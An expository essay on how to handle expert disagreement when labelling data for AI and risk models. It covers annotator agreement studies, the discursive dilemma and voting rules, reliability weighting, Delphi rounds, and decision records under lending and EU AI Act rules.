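Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, recorded what kind of disagreement the experts had. Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer that doctors often treat for years, so the facts about one patient may be scattered over dozens of documents. Four oncologists answered 500 questions about 100 patients, such as whether a patient qualified for a certain therapy. Two oncologists worked independently on each patient. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on questions that a single document could answer and 0.57 on questions that required applying several criteria across documents.

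The two oncologists agreed on 326 questions. A senior haematologist settled another 143, and the team excluded the remaining 31, mostly because neither oncologist had given an answer. The haematologist sorted disputes into five categories and separately counted the questions that only one oncologist had answered. The last column lists steps a developer could take for each kind.

| Kind of dispute | Number | Share | Possible response |
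|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent answers in different words | 56 | 39.2% | Count them as agreement |
| An error that would not change care | 52 | 36.4% | Correct the label |
| Different conclusions that would change care | 12 | 8.4% | Keep both views and ask more experts |
| Ambiguous question or record | 10 | 7.0% | Rewrite the question or add information |
| Only one oncologist answered | 8 | 5.6% | Get another opinion |
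| Different levels of detail | 5 | 3.5% | State how much detail is needed |

Only 8.4% of the settled disputes were clinically significant, or 2.4% of all 500 questions. A developer who knew only that the oncologists had failed to agree on a third of the questions would think their disagreements were much more serious than they were.

The categories also helped the team evaluate the AI system it was testing. The system made errors on 12.2% of questions, close to the 13.6% on which the oncologists had disagreed because of an error or a difference in conclusions. But 33 of the system's 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the 64 disagreements between oncologists.

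The same haematologist had drafted the questions and settled the disputes alone, so the 8.4% is one specialist's opinion of what would change a patient's care. When the AI system's answer differed from the settled reference answer, the haematologist found both defensible in 39 of 115 cases and the reference wrong in 11. The oncologists' agreement covers only their answers, so two who reached the same conclusion from different documents count as agreeing, just as two physicians do when they mark the same step for different errors.

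### Same verdict, different reason

Two experts can agree or disagree on a verdict, and either way their reasons can match or differ. All four combinations occur in Hong and colleagues' item about an author's hunches, where three annotators saw a contradiction and a fourth said the text leaves the question open. In the invented medical example, physicians A and B judge an answer that advises the 80-year-old, who takes warfarin, not to take ibuprofen.

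| Verdict | Reason | Two annotators | Physicians A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Both infer a contradiction from what the author knew or showed | Both approve because ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause bleeding |
| Same | Different | Both see a contradiction, one by inference and one because the text never calls the hunches unrealistic | Both approve, A because of the warfarin and B because of the patient's age |
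| Different | Same | Both rely on what the text leaves out, but only one sees a contradiction | Both consider the bleeding risk, but B rejects the answer because it gives no explicit warning |
| Different | Different | One infers a contradiction, and the other says the text leaves the question open | A approves because of the warfarin, and B rejects the answer because it never asks what causes the pain |

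When A and B approve the same answer for different reasons, their disagreement shows only with patients for whom those reasons lead to different answers. If the next patient is also 80 but takes no warfarin, B will still object to ibuprofen and A may not. A model trained on their shared verdict could have learned either physician's rule.

The reverse problem occurs when both physicians consider the bleeding risk but give different verdicts because they disagree about how much an answer has to cover. A developer could settle that by stating whether the answer must include a warning. But a developer who sees only the verdicts might conclude that the physicians disagree about the danger of ibuprofen, and look for more medical evidence.

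Agreement on a verdict can be a poor predictor of agreement on the reasons for it. In one of the two datasets from Hong and colleagues, annotators shared a type of reason only 2 percentage points less often when their verdicts split two against two than when all four agreed. In the other dataset, the gap was 20 points. In both, annotators who gave the same type of reason agreed on the verdict more closely than annotators who gave the same verdict agreed on the type of reason.

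*LITEX* (2025) examined 1,002 similar items, each with a single verdict and at least three explanations of it. In 61% of them, the explanations used more than one type of reasoning. Even people who highlight the same words may have different reasons. Two annotators explaining a contradiction both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one said that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other said that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Similarly, a physician who highlights "warfarin" identifies evidence without explaining why it matters.

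Researchers could compare physicians in a similar way using the original annotations from MedPRMBench, because the physicians could correct both the type and the location of each error.

### What clearer criteria and more context can fix

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better criteria alone will not do much to reduce disagreement, because the criterion explains so little of it. This doesn't follow from their data, which compare 34 existing criteria with one another. If all 34 were equally vague, the choice of criterion would explain none of the disagreement, yet clearer wording could still reduce it for every criterion. Testing this would require physicians to grade the same answers under the old wording and the new.

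Adding missing context could reduce disagreement more than the reported statistics suggest. The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. But if disagreement in the 3,420 vague cases fell from 28.0% to 13.2%, the rate across all 8,526 cases would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, removing nearly a third of the disputes. This is a best case because it assumes that vagueness caused all the extra disagreement.

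More information can increase disagreement. When Riedler and colleagues replaced a written caption with the photograph it described, disagreement fell on 63 of 225 items and rose on 85. The photograph settled some questions but also gave people new details to interpret. In medicine, adding facts can also defeat the purpose of a test, because real patients often leave out important information that a good model should ask for. If a developer adds the patient's medicines to every test conversation, physicians may agree more, but the test will no longer measure whether the model asks about them.

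Rewriting a criterion works best when experts share a reason but apply different standards. The criterion "warns explicitly about bleeding" would settle whether the answer in the example needs a warning. Splitting a broad criterion can also reveal hidden disagreements. Physicians A and B would both mark "gives safe advice about painkillers" as met, but they might disagree about adding "advises against ibuprofen because of the patient's age". The developer would then know about their disagreement before training the model.

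In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to find instructions that need rewriting. Two education experts had written rules for labelling what tutors do in mathematics lessons, with 29 labels and the option of choosing none. Six language models from different companies applied an early version of the rules to 6,595 remarks by tutors. The team measured the models' disagreement on each remark by entropy, as the bail researchers did for verdicts on fairness. The score is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they all choose different labels. High scores suggested that a rule was unclear, and the experts gave feedback on some of those cases in three ways. The table shows how often the six models' combined labels then matched the experts' agreed labels on 4,032 other remarks. If the team tried several versions of a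 method, the table shows the best one.

| How the rules were revised | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, no revision | None | 53.4% |
| Language model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions about the rules | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and explained why | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
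| Experts revised the rules themselves over six months | About 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

In the most successful method, a language model turned the experts' labels and reasons into new rules. The main comparison did not include labels without reasons, so it is unclear how much the reasons added. The time saving is also smaller than it looks, because the experts' three hours of feedback drew on the six months they had just spent learning the material.

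A medical team could use this method to decide which answers physicians should discuss, but it would miss any case in which all the models made the same mistake. He and colleagues also measured success against labels that the two experts had already agreed on. Their method helped models follow a shared view, but the surgeons and family doctors who reviewed CLR-voyance did not share one. If those physicians explained their preferences, a language model could write one rule that rewards exhaustive testing and another that penalises it, but someone would still have to choose which rule to use for each patient.

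## How to combine experts' conflicting judgments about reasons

If experts still disagree about a reason after a developer has rewritten the question and supplied the missing facts, someone has to combine their judgments into one decision. The usual method is a vote, but votes can contradict one another when a reason has to pass more than one test.

Suppose a court lets a bail score use a feature only if it causally affects missed court dates and is fair to use. Three experts consider one such candidate, how often a defendant has moved house. Expert A thinks frequent moves cause people to miss the letters telling them when to appear, and sees nothing unfair in counting moves. Expert B agrees about the letters but thinks it unfair to penalise evicted tenants. Expert C thinks poverty causes both the moves and the missed dates, so moving has no effect of its own, but thinks it fair for a court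 to consider housing history.

| | Causal? | Fair? | Allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each expert's answers are consistent. The court's rule allows any feature that is both causal and fair. Two of the three experts find the feature causal and two find it fair, but two would forbid it.

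Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because they first noticed it in courts with several judges. In their standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. The defendant loses if the court counts votes on the two issues and wins if it counts votes on liability. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma, since it can affect any group that reasons from shared tests to a verdict.

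More tests can make the conflict worse. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the purchase, even though a majority accepts each condition. A panel that voted separately on three tests for a feature could likewise approve a feature that none of its members would allow.

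### Why a better voting rule does not solve the problem

List and Pettit proved that no method of combining yes-or-no judgments on connected questions can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, provided that each expert's own views are complete and consistent.
- It gives every expert the same weight.
- It treats every question alike, so the group's answer to a question depends only on how the experts answered that question.
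- It produces group answers that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows logically from them.

The bail panel shows why. Three statements have two supporters each: "moving is causal", "moving is fair" and "moving is not both causal and fair". A method that treats all experts alike and all questions alike can use only the number of supporters, so it must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group must hold that moving is both causal and fair, because it has to answer that question, but it has also rejected the statement that moving is causal. The full proof covers any group of two or more people.

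Every workable method therefore gives up one of the conditions. A group can give up completeness, for example, by adopting only answers with very strong support. For three connected questions, List and Pettit's formula prevents contradictions by requiring more than two-thirds of the votes on each. A panel of three would have to be unanimous, so the bail panel would have no answer to any of its questions. The developer would then use a default, so if the score already counts moves, it would keep counting them. A court that uses this method should choose the default before the vote, for instance by keeping new features out until the panel agrees on them.

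### Voting on the tests or on the feature

Under a premise-based rule, the experts vote on each test, and the results determine the verdict. Under a conclusion-based rule, each expert applies the tests privately and votes only on whether to allow the feature. The premise-based rule would allow the bail score to count moves, and the conclusion-based rule would forbid it.

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare how often the two rules reach the right answer, assuming that there is one. Suppose each of three experts is right about each test 70% of the time, independently of the other experts and of the other test. A majority is right about a test if all three experts are right or exactly two are:

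0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If the feature really is causal and fair, the premise-based rule allows it when the majority is right about both tests, which has a probability of 0.784² = 0.61. Under the conclusion-based rule, an expert votes to allow the feature only after getting both tests right, with a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. The chance that at least two of the three do so is

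0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.118 + 0.367 = 0.485

If the feature is neither causal nor fair, the premise-based rule allows it only when the majority is wrong on both questions, which happens with probability 0.216² = 0.047. A single expert makes both mistakes with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so the conclusion-based rule allows the feature with probability 0.09³ + 3 × 0.09² × 0.91 = 0.023. The table also includes features that pass one test and fail the other.

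| The feature is | Right decision | Premise-based rule is right | Conclusion-based rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal and fair | Allow | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | Forbid | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | Forbid | 95% | 98% |

The premise-based rule is more likely to allow a feature that the court should forbid, and the conclusion-based rule is more likely to forbid a legitimate one. Neither is more accurate in general. If half of all features pass each test, and the tests are independent, both rules are right about 81% of the time. If 70% pass each test, the premise-based rule is right 74% of the time and the conclusion-based rule 70%. If only 30% pass each test, the figures are 87% and 89%, but a court could reach 91% by forbidding every feature without consulting any experts. The choice between the rules should therefore depend on which mistake does more harm rather than on overall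 accuracy. A hospital may miss sick patients if it wrongly removes a real sign of disease, while a court may jail people because of an unfair feature it wrongly kept.

Panel size also matters. With 11 experts of the same ability, the premise-based rule allows a legitimate feature 85% of the time, but the conclusion-based rule allows it only 47% of the time. Each expert has two chances to make a mistake, so each is slightly more likely than not to reject a legitimate feature, and adding experts makes the majority more likely to reject it too. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that this happens whenever experts are right about each test more than half the time but less than about 71% of the time.

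They also count how often a group is right for the right reasons. In every row of the table, the premise-based panel judges both tests correctly 61% of the time. In the conclusion-based panel, a majority of members are right about both tests only 49% of the time, even in the bottom row, where the panel's verdict is nearly always correct. This matters if a developer reuses the panel's findings, for example by applying its view of moving house to a question about homelessness. People can also challenge findings on each test. A defendant who knows the panel considered moving a cause of missed court dates can produce evidence that it is not.

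The calculations rest on assumptions that most panels don't meet. An expert who dislikes a feature may mark it down on both tests, as respondents in the bail survey may have done. If every expert gave the same answer to both tests, the two rules would always give the same result, and voting on the tests separately would add nothing. It may also make no sense to say that an expert is right about fairness 70% of the time, because questions about fairness may have no correct answer.

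The premise-based rule also rewards insincere votes. Expert B thinks that moving is causal but wants to forbid the feature. B can get that verdict by voting "no" on causation as well as on fairness, which turns a 2–1 majority for causation into a 2–1 majority against it. Under the conclusion-based rule, B can simply vote against the feature. A court could make insincere voting harder by requiring evidence for every vote on causation, but a determined expert can usually find some.

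The outcome can also depend on how finely a panel divides the tests. Suppose one expert thinks that moving matters only because letters get lost, another thinks it matters only because people end up living far from the court, and a third thinks it doesn't matter at all. Two of the three think moving is causal, but each explanation loses by two votes to one. The panel will therefore reject causation if it votes on each explanation, but accept it if it votes on causation itself. Fixing the questions in advance at least stops anyone from choosing the version that suits them after seeing the answers.

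Some experts will object to the order of reasoning. A person may be surer that nobody should stay in jail because of an eviction than of any general definition of fairness. If the feature passes the tests, that person will conclude that the tests are wrong. List and Pettit accept that nothing marks some questions as premises and others as conclusions, so a panel has to agree on the order before it can use this rule.

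### Giving reliable experts more weight

Both voting rules give a careless expert as much weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The method, developed with patient records in mind, starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority view. It then repeatedly estimates everyone's errors and revises the answers, giving more weight to people who made fewer errors. STAPLE, which merged the pathologists' outlines, works in much the same way.

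A simplified example shows how agreement can reveal reliability. Three experts judge whether each of 100 features is causal. A and B agree on 82 of them, and C agrees with each of the others on 58. Suppose each expert is equally likely to err in either direction. Two experts who are right at rates a and b will then agree at the rate ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If all three do better than chance, the only rates that fit are 90% for A, 90% for B and 60% for C:

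- A and B: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- A and C, or B and C: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

Nobody had to know which features are causal. With these rates, A's vote outweighs the votes of five people like C, by the same arithmetic as in the STAPLE example.

Dawid and Skene's method works well when disagreement comes from mistakes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates 12 annotators, two of whom are hostile. With five judgments per item, majority voting recovers 87.3% of the true labels, a simpler weighting scheme 88.1%, and Dawid and Skene's method 94.4%. But much of this advantage comes from detecting the hostile annotators. When mediocre annotators replace them, the gain over majority voting falls to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. A panel of honest specialists should expect a gain closer to this smaller one.

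The method fails when a minority applies a different standard. Suppose the three experts now judge whether 100 features are fair. A and B share one standard, C has a stricter one, and all three apply their standards correctly. The standards give different answers for 40 features, so A and B agree on all 100, and C agrees with each of them on 60. The same calculation rates A and B as 100% reliable and C as 60% reliable, which is also the rating C received for careless work on causation. A developer who used these weights would ignore C's standard entirely.

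Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found this pattern in real judgments about whether chatbot conversations were safe. In one collection, more than 100 people rated each conversation, and the raters were divided on many of them. Dawid and Skene's method nevertheless gave one answer a probability above 99% for 98% of the conversations. It treated the division as rater error, estimating that raters recognised safe conversations only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli compared the results with the raw votes, so the test measures how much disagreement the method removes, not whether the votes were right.

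One option is to estimate a separate truth for each group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The two groups held different views on some items, and annotators in both sometimes answered at random. As the share of divisive items grew, Dawid and Skene's method and related methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view. A method that allowed each group its own answer recovered most of both groups' views and still identified many of the unreliable annotators. But it requires knowing who belongs to which group, assumes that everyone in a group shares one standard, and needs far more judgments than a panel of three experts can supply.

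Shared mistakes are a problem even for factual questions. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for evaluating AI systems that also estimates raters' reliability, assumes that raters err independently, and its developers warn that shared biases or social influence can break that assumption. If A and B learned the same wrong theory from the same teacher, their agreement will make them look reliable. A court could avoid this by scoring experts on questions that later evidence has settled, such as whether a feature still predicted missed court dates after the court began sending text reminders. It could not score judgments about fairness this way, because there is no answer key to check them against.

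### Letting experts reconsider

Experts can also revise their answers before anyone combines them. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation, lets them do so without meeting. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment with repeated questionnaires. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the method: the organisers report opinions without names, the experts receive a summary after each round, and the group's final answer is a statistic. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend or reconsider it.

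Suppose seven experts estimate how many percentage points frequent moves add to the chance of missing a court date. They answer 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 15. The middle half runs from 1 to 6, so the experts who answered 0 and 15 fall outside it and explain their answers. The one who answered 15 may know of a study that the others missed, or may have forgotten to compare defendants with similar records. The others read the explanations without knowing who wrote them, which helps a junior researcher with a good argument persuade a famous one.

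Dalkey reports that opinions usually converge strongly over the rounds. This doesn't show that the experts are right, since they may move towards the middle because they are tired or reluctant to stand out. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, Sackman concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and saw possible value in it only as an informal exercise. Also, only the outliers have to defend their answers, so nobody examines a mistake that most of the experts share. Organisers can reduce these problems by asking some experts in the middle for their reasons too, and by asking anyone who changes an answer which argument led them to change it.

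Discussion can remove a contradiction without producing agreement. Suppose expert C, after reading B's argument about evictions, decides that counting moves is unfair as well as irrelevant. A now considers moving both causal and fair to use, B considers it causal but unfair, and C considers it neither causal nor fair. The majority finds moving causal but unfair and forbids it, which is consistent and matches B's view. List and Pettit explain that majority voting avoids contradictions whenever an odd number of experts can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say "yes" are all at one end. The group then adopts the views of the person in the middle. A moderator can aim for this kind of alignment rather than full agreement, though no one can guarantee it, and discussion may move the experts further apart.

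### Vetoes for legal bans

An expert panel should not vote on whether a statute forbids a feature, such as marital status in lending. The lender can give a lawyer a veto and consult the lawyer first, so that analysts do not spend time on a feature they cannot use.

A veto gives up the condition that everyone has equal weight. That is easy to defend for a clear legal ban, because the lawyer is reporting a decision the legislature has already made, but harder to defend for other kinds of objection. If each of the three experts in the earlier calculation had a veto, a legitimate feature would be accepted only 12% of the time (0.49³). Adding even one veto to the premise-based rule, held by a lawyer who wrongly objects to one lawful feature in ten, would reduce its acceptance rate for legitimate features from 61% to 55%.

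The law is also often unclear. American lawyers now disagree about whether the credit statute covers neutral factors with unequal effects, and a cautious lawyer might veto every such factor. The lawyer would then be making the lender's policy while appearing only to report the law. A lender can limit this by requiring the lawyer to name the provision that forbids the factor. If the lawyer can say only that the factor might lead to a lawsuit, the lender's managers should decide whether to accept the risk. List and Pettit suggest a similar safeguard for groups, letting a sufficient number of members appeal decisions by anyone with special authority.

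### Keeping more than one verdict

A developer can also keep the experts' conflicting judgments rather than choose between them. Soft labels do this by recording the share of experts who hold each view. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys models that go further and predict each annotator's answer separately. Some have a shared core with a separate output for each annotator. Others learn a numerical description of each annotator and combine it with the item, which is more practical when there are thousands of annotators and each has judged only a few items.

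Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, divided a model into specialised parts and used annotators' demographic groups to decide which parts handled a judgment. Across five datasets, this worked best where people disagreed most and where their backgrounds predicted their answers. It did worse on a safety dataset where backgrounds mattered little. A medical developer could try the same design with specialties in place of demographic groups, so that one model separately predicts what surgeons and family doctors want from an answer. The results suggest this would help only if specialty explains the disagreement.

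Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learn2Agree*, trained models on every expert's labels and on how far the experts agreed. They scored a model by how well it agreed with the experts compared with how well the experts agreed with one another, with 1 meaning equally well. Models trained on majority labels scored 1.04 on physiotherapists' judgments of how people with chronic pain move, but only 0.76 on bone X-rays. The new method improved agreement on both. Agreement is a sensible goal for the pain data, since no objective test exists, but a more doubtful one for bone X-rays, because a later examination can show that the experts were wrong.

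Keeping every expert's judgment also preserves their mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Small panels also make it harder for models to learn where people disagree. Kohli trained models on items that 100 people had judged, then repeated the training with fewer judgments per item. With three people per item, the models achieved 81% of the possible improvement in matching the vote shares, but only 51% of the improvement in recognising which items people disagreed about. Recognising those items well took 20 to 50 people per item. These were judgments about short sentences, so the numbers may differ for specialists, but the results strengthen the case for having more than three pathologists per image.

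The bigger objection is that many decisions allow only one answer. A hospital can treat chest drains differently in triage and in counting past cases because the two tasks are separate, but a court must either release a defendant or keep them in jail. If the court shows the judge two risk scores, one that counts moves and one that does not, the judge has to settle the experts' dispute, probably with less time and less knowledge of the evidence than the experts had. This arrangement is reasonable for a dispute about fairness, which a judge may have the authority to settle, but poor for a dispute about causation.

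### Why the developer asked the experts

The right way to combine judgments depends on what the developer wanted from the experts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgments train language models. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, which means that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

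The table applies Coyne's distinctions to judgments about reasons.

| Role | Whom to ask | What to do with conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Take the majority view, and overrule it if it departs from the developer's policy |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Vote, weight by reliability or let the experts reconsider |
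| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Keep the share behind each view |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Use a procedure that its members can accept as fair, such as majority rule |

A method that suits one role can defeat the purpose of another. Coyne's example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they counted it against applicants for annotation work if the applicants agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense for annotators who are supposed to apply the researchers' policy, but if annotators are supposed to represent the public, it would remove the dissent that the developer claimed to want. Reliability weighting would also weaken that dissent, because it reduces a person's vote for disagreeing with the majority. A low kappa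 is a warning sign if experts are reporting facts, but it is to be expected if they are representing a divided public.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role in each. For the bail panel, causation is a question of evidence. A, B and C can vote on it, reconsider it or, better, wait for a study that compares defendants with similar incomes and different housing histories. But the court chose these experts for their knowledge of bail, which gives them no special right to decide what is fair to defendants. Coyne argues that annotators can gain such authority only as members of a random or representative group, and probably only if the organisation agrees to be bound by them. The court could therefore put the question of fairness to a citizens' panel or leave it to the legislature. This is still a premise-based rule, but with different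 voters for each test. Nobody votes on the feature as a whole, so the findings cannot contradict a majority verdict.

Developers can abuse this arrangement. A hospital might announce that its physicians decide which reasons a model may use, while its engineers quietly discard the judgments they dislike. The physicians would then take some of the blame for choices they did not make. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can hide who is responsible. If a company is really extending its own judgment, it would do better to say so and accept the responsibility.

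Separate questions also cost more to run, and the bail surveys suggest that people do not easily keep facts and values apart. Even if they do, two yes-or-no tests cannot record the view that a feature is slightly unfair but prevents many missed court dates. Coyne leaves open how to balance separate values, but points out that this again raises the choice of whether designers, experts or the public should have that role. For bail, setting the balance means deciding how many defendants stay in jail, which is a good reason not to leave it to whoever builds the score.

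## How to record the disagreement and audit the model

A regulator, a new modeller or an outvoted expert may later want to revisit the result, however the developer combined the experts' judgments. The kidney task force published the attributes it considered but not its members' objections or weights, so outsiders cannot rework its choice. A decision record avoids this problem by storing who judged a reason, on what grounds, what dissent there was and what the group decided.

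### A record for one disputed feature

Take the lender that was considering the name of an applicant's college. Suppose its lending committee consults the modeller, the fair-lending statistician and the lawyer, then decides to use graduation and subject instead. The first part of its record describes the decision.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Name of the college on the application form. Does not include degree subject or whether the applicant graduated |
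| Intended use | Approving or refusing personal loans. Not mortgages, interest rates or marketing |
| Combining rule, fixed September 1, 2026 | The lawyer can veto a feature by naming the provision that forbids it. The modeller and statistician advise on prediction. The committee decides on fairness |
| Decision, September 22, 2026 | Remove the name and use graduation and subject |
| Ground | A college can start admitting different students, and its name would then be a poor guide to new applicants. The committee also thinks it unfair to reward family wealth |
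| Dissent | The modeller expects 15 more defaults, costing $90,000, and thinks the name partly measures skill |
| Reopen if | A study of graduates with similar family wealth finds that the name still predicts repayment, or the change causes more than 30 extra defaults |

The second part gives each expert's view on the four questions.

| | Modeller | Statistician | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the feature really present? | Yes, 194 of 200 sampled names matched college records | Yes | No opinion |
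| Does it bear on repayment? | Yes, it prevents 100 defaults | It predicts repayment, but probably through parents' wealth | No opinion |
| Is it fair to use? | Yes, a degree is an achievement | No, applicants did not choose their parents | No opinion |
| Is it lawful? | No opinion | No opinion | Yes under federal credit law, unless someone chose it to exclude a protected group |
| Evidence | Comparison of three models on 30,000 applications | Ratio of approval rates: 0.71 with the name, 0.90 without | Regulation B as amended in July 2026 |
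| Interests | Bonus depends on the default rate | Sells fairness audits to lenders | Works for the lender |

The entry for the feature is narrow because, if the committee had written "education", nobody could tell whether it had also rejected the degree subject. The intended use matters because a feature can be acceptable for one purpose and not another. For example, a model may use chest drains to count past cases but not for triage. A mortgage would be a new use, so the lender needs a new record if it starts to offer them.

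"No opinion" is a separate answer because a blank could mean either that the lawyer saw no problem or that nobody asked the lawyer. The combining rule has its own date because voting on the tests and voting on the feature can give opposite results, so a committee that chooses the rule after seeing the votes is in effect choosing the result. The dissent should be in the modeller's own words because the people who won the argument may present a weak version of the modeller's objection.

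The lender should also keep the individual judgments after combining them. The transplant network could restore waiting time only to patients whose old laboratory results still existed. A developer who has kept only majority labels will likewise lack records needed to make corrections if a rule turns out to be wrong.

### What published templates leave out

Developers already have templates for describing their data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is a list of questions for a dataset's creators, including who collected the data, how much they earned and whether the raw data still exist. Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) adds a description of the annotators, such as their age, native language and training. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a decision record, with questions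 about patterns of disagreement and how individual answers became the final labels.

These templates mainly concern labels rather than the reasons for them. A hospital could complete all three for a set of X-rays and report that its radiologists disagreed on 20% of films, without recording that they disagreed about the word "portable". A reader would not learn whether the radiologists saw different things, held different causal beliefs or had different purposes. The simplest remedy is for developers to attach a decision record for each disputed reason to the template they already use.

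### What the law requires

American lenders must keep some of this material anyway. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, part of Regulation B, requires a lender to keep each consumer's application, the information used to evaluate it and any written statement of reasons for a refusal. The lender must keep these records for 25 months after telling the applicant the result, or longer if it learns that it is under investigation. The period for most business credit is 12 months. If a computer makes the decision only from data that staff have entered, the lender can comply by keeping those data. A lender that replaced its model and kept no copy could therefore follow the rule and still be unable to reproduce a score.

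A lender that writes down a dissent may have to disclose it. Regulation B protects the results of some voluntary self-tests, but only if the test produces new information, for example by sending fictitious applicants to a branch. According to the Federal Reserve's official commentary, this protection does not cover a statistical analysis of existing loan files. It also does not cover underwriting standards, or committee minutes that show why the lender refused an application. A regulator could probably see the statistician's approval ratios.

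Recording the dissent can help a lender, although a cautious lawyer might advise the committee to leave it out. Since July 2026 the federal rule has depended on why a lender uses a variable, and a record made at the time of the decision is good evidence of that. The record helps a lender with an honest reason but hurts one whose manager wanted to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. Tidying it up afterwards doesn't help, because emails and earlier drafts may contradict it.

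Bank regulators recommend something closer to a full decision record. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to document key modelling choices, assumptions and qualitative judgments. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. By that standard, a bank that records a modeller's dissent should also require someone to answer it.

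The guidance is not binding, however. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another of the three agencies, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the withdrawal and the agencies' plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

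The European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on "high-risk" systems, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, will start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will start on August 2, 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, a system already in use before its date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

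The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the developer of a high-risk system must document, including the rationale for key design choices, any trade-offs, the labelling procedures, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The list does not mention disagreement among labellers, so a developer could probably comply by writing "majority vote of three radiologists".

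Developers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Future of Life Institute, *Article 18*). High-risk systems must also log events automatically (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). Developers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*) and the organisations that use a system (European Commission, *Article 26*) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep both the documentation and the logs under financial services law instead. Six months is short for an audit of reasons, since a borrower may take years to default. A developer who wants to check a rule against outcomes will need to keep logs for longer, as far as privacy law allows.

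### Auditing the process

An audit of the process checks whether the experts' judgments were sound and whether developers followed the records. It can start by asking the same experts to judge a sample of items again several weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers, anyone else's or the model's.

Repeated judgments make it possible to separate inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion, which the HealthBench data could not do because no physician graded a case twice. Suppose experts repeat their own yes-or-no verdicts 80% of the time. Two equally inconsistent experts who held the same view on every item would also agree with each other 80% of the time. On items where they held opposite views, they would agree only 20% of the time, when one of them slipped. If they actually agree on 65% of items, and d is the share on which their views differ, then

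0.80(1 − d) + 0.20d = 0.65

which gives d = 0.25. The experts hold different views on a quarter of the items, and inconsistency accounts for the rest of their disagreement. Clearer instructions might reduce the inconsistency, but more ratings from the same two people would not remove the difference in views. The estimate of d will be too high if experts remember their earlier answers, because they will then seem more consistent than they are.

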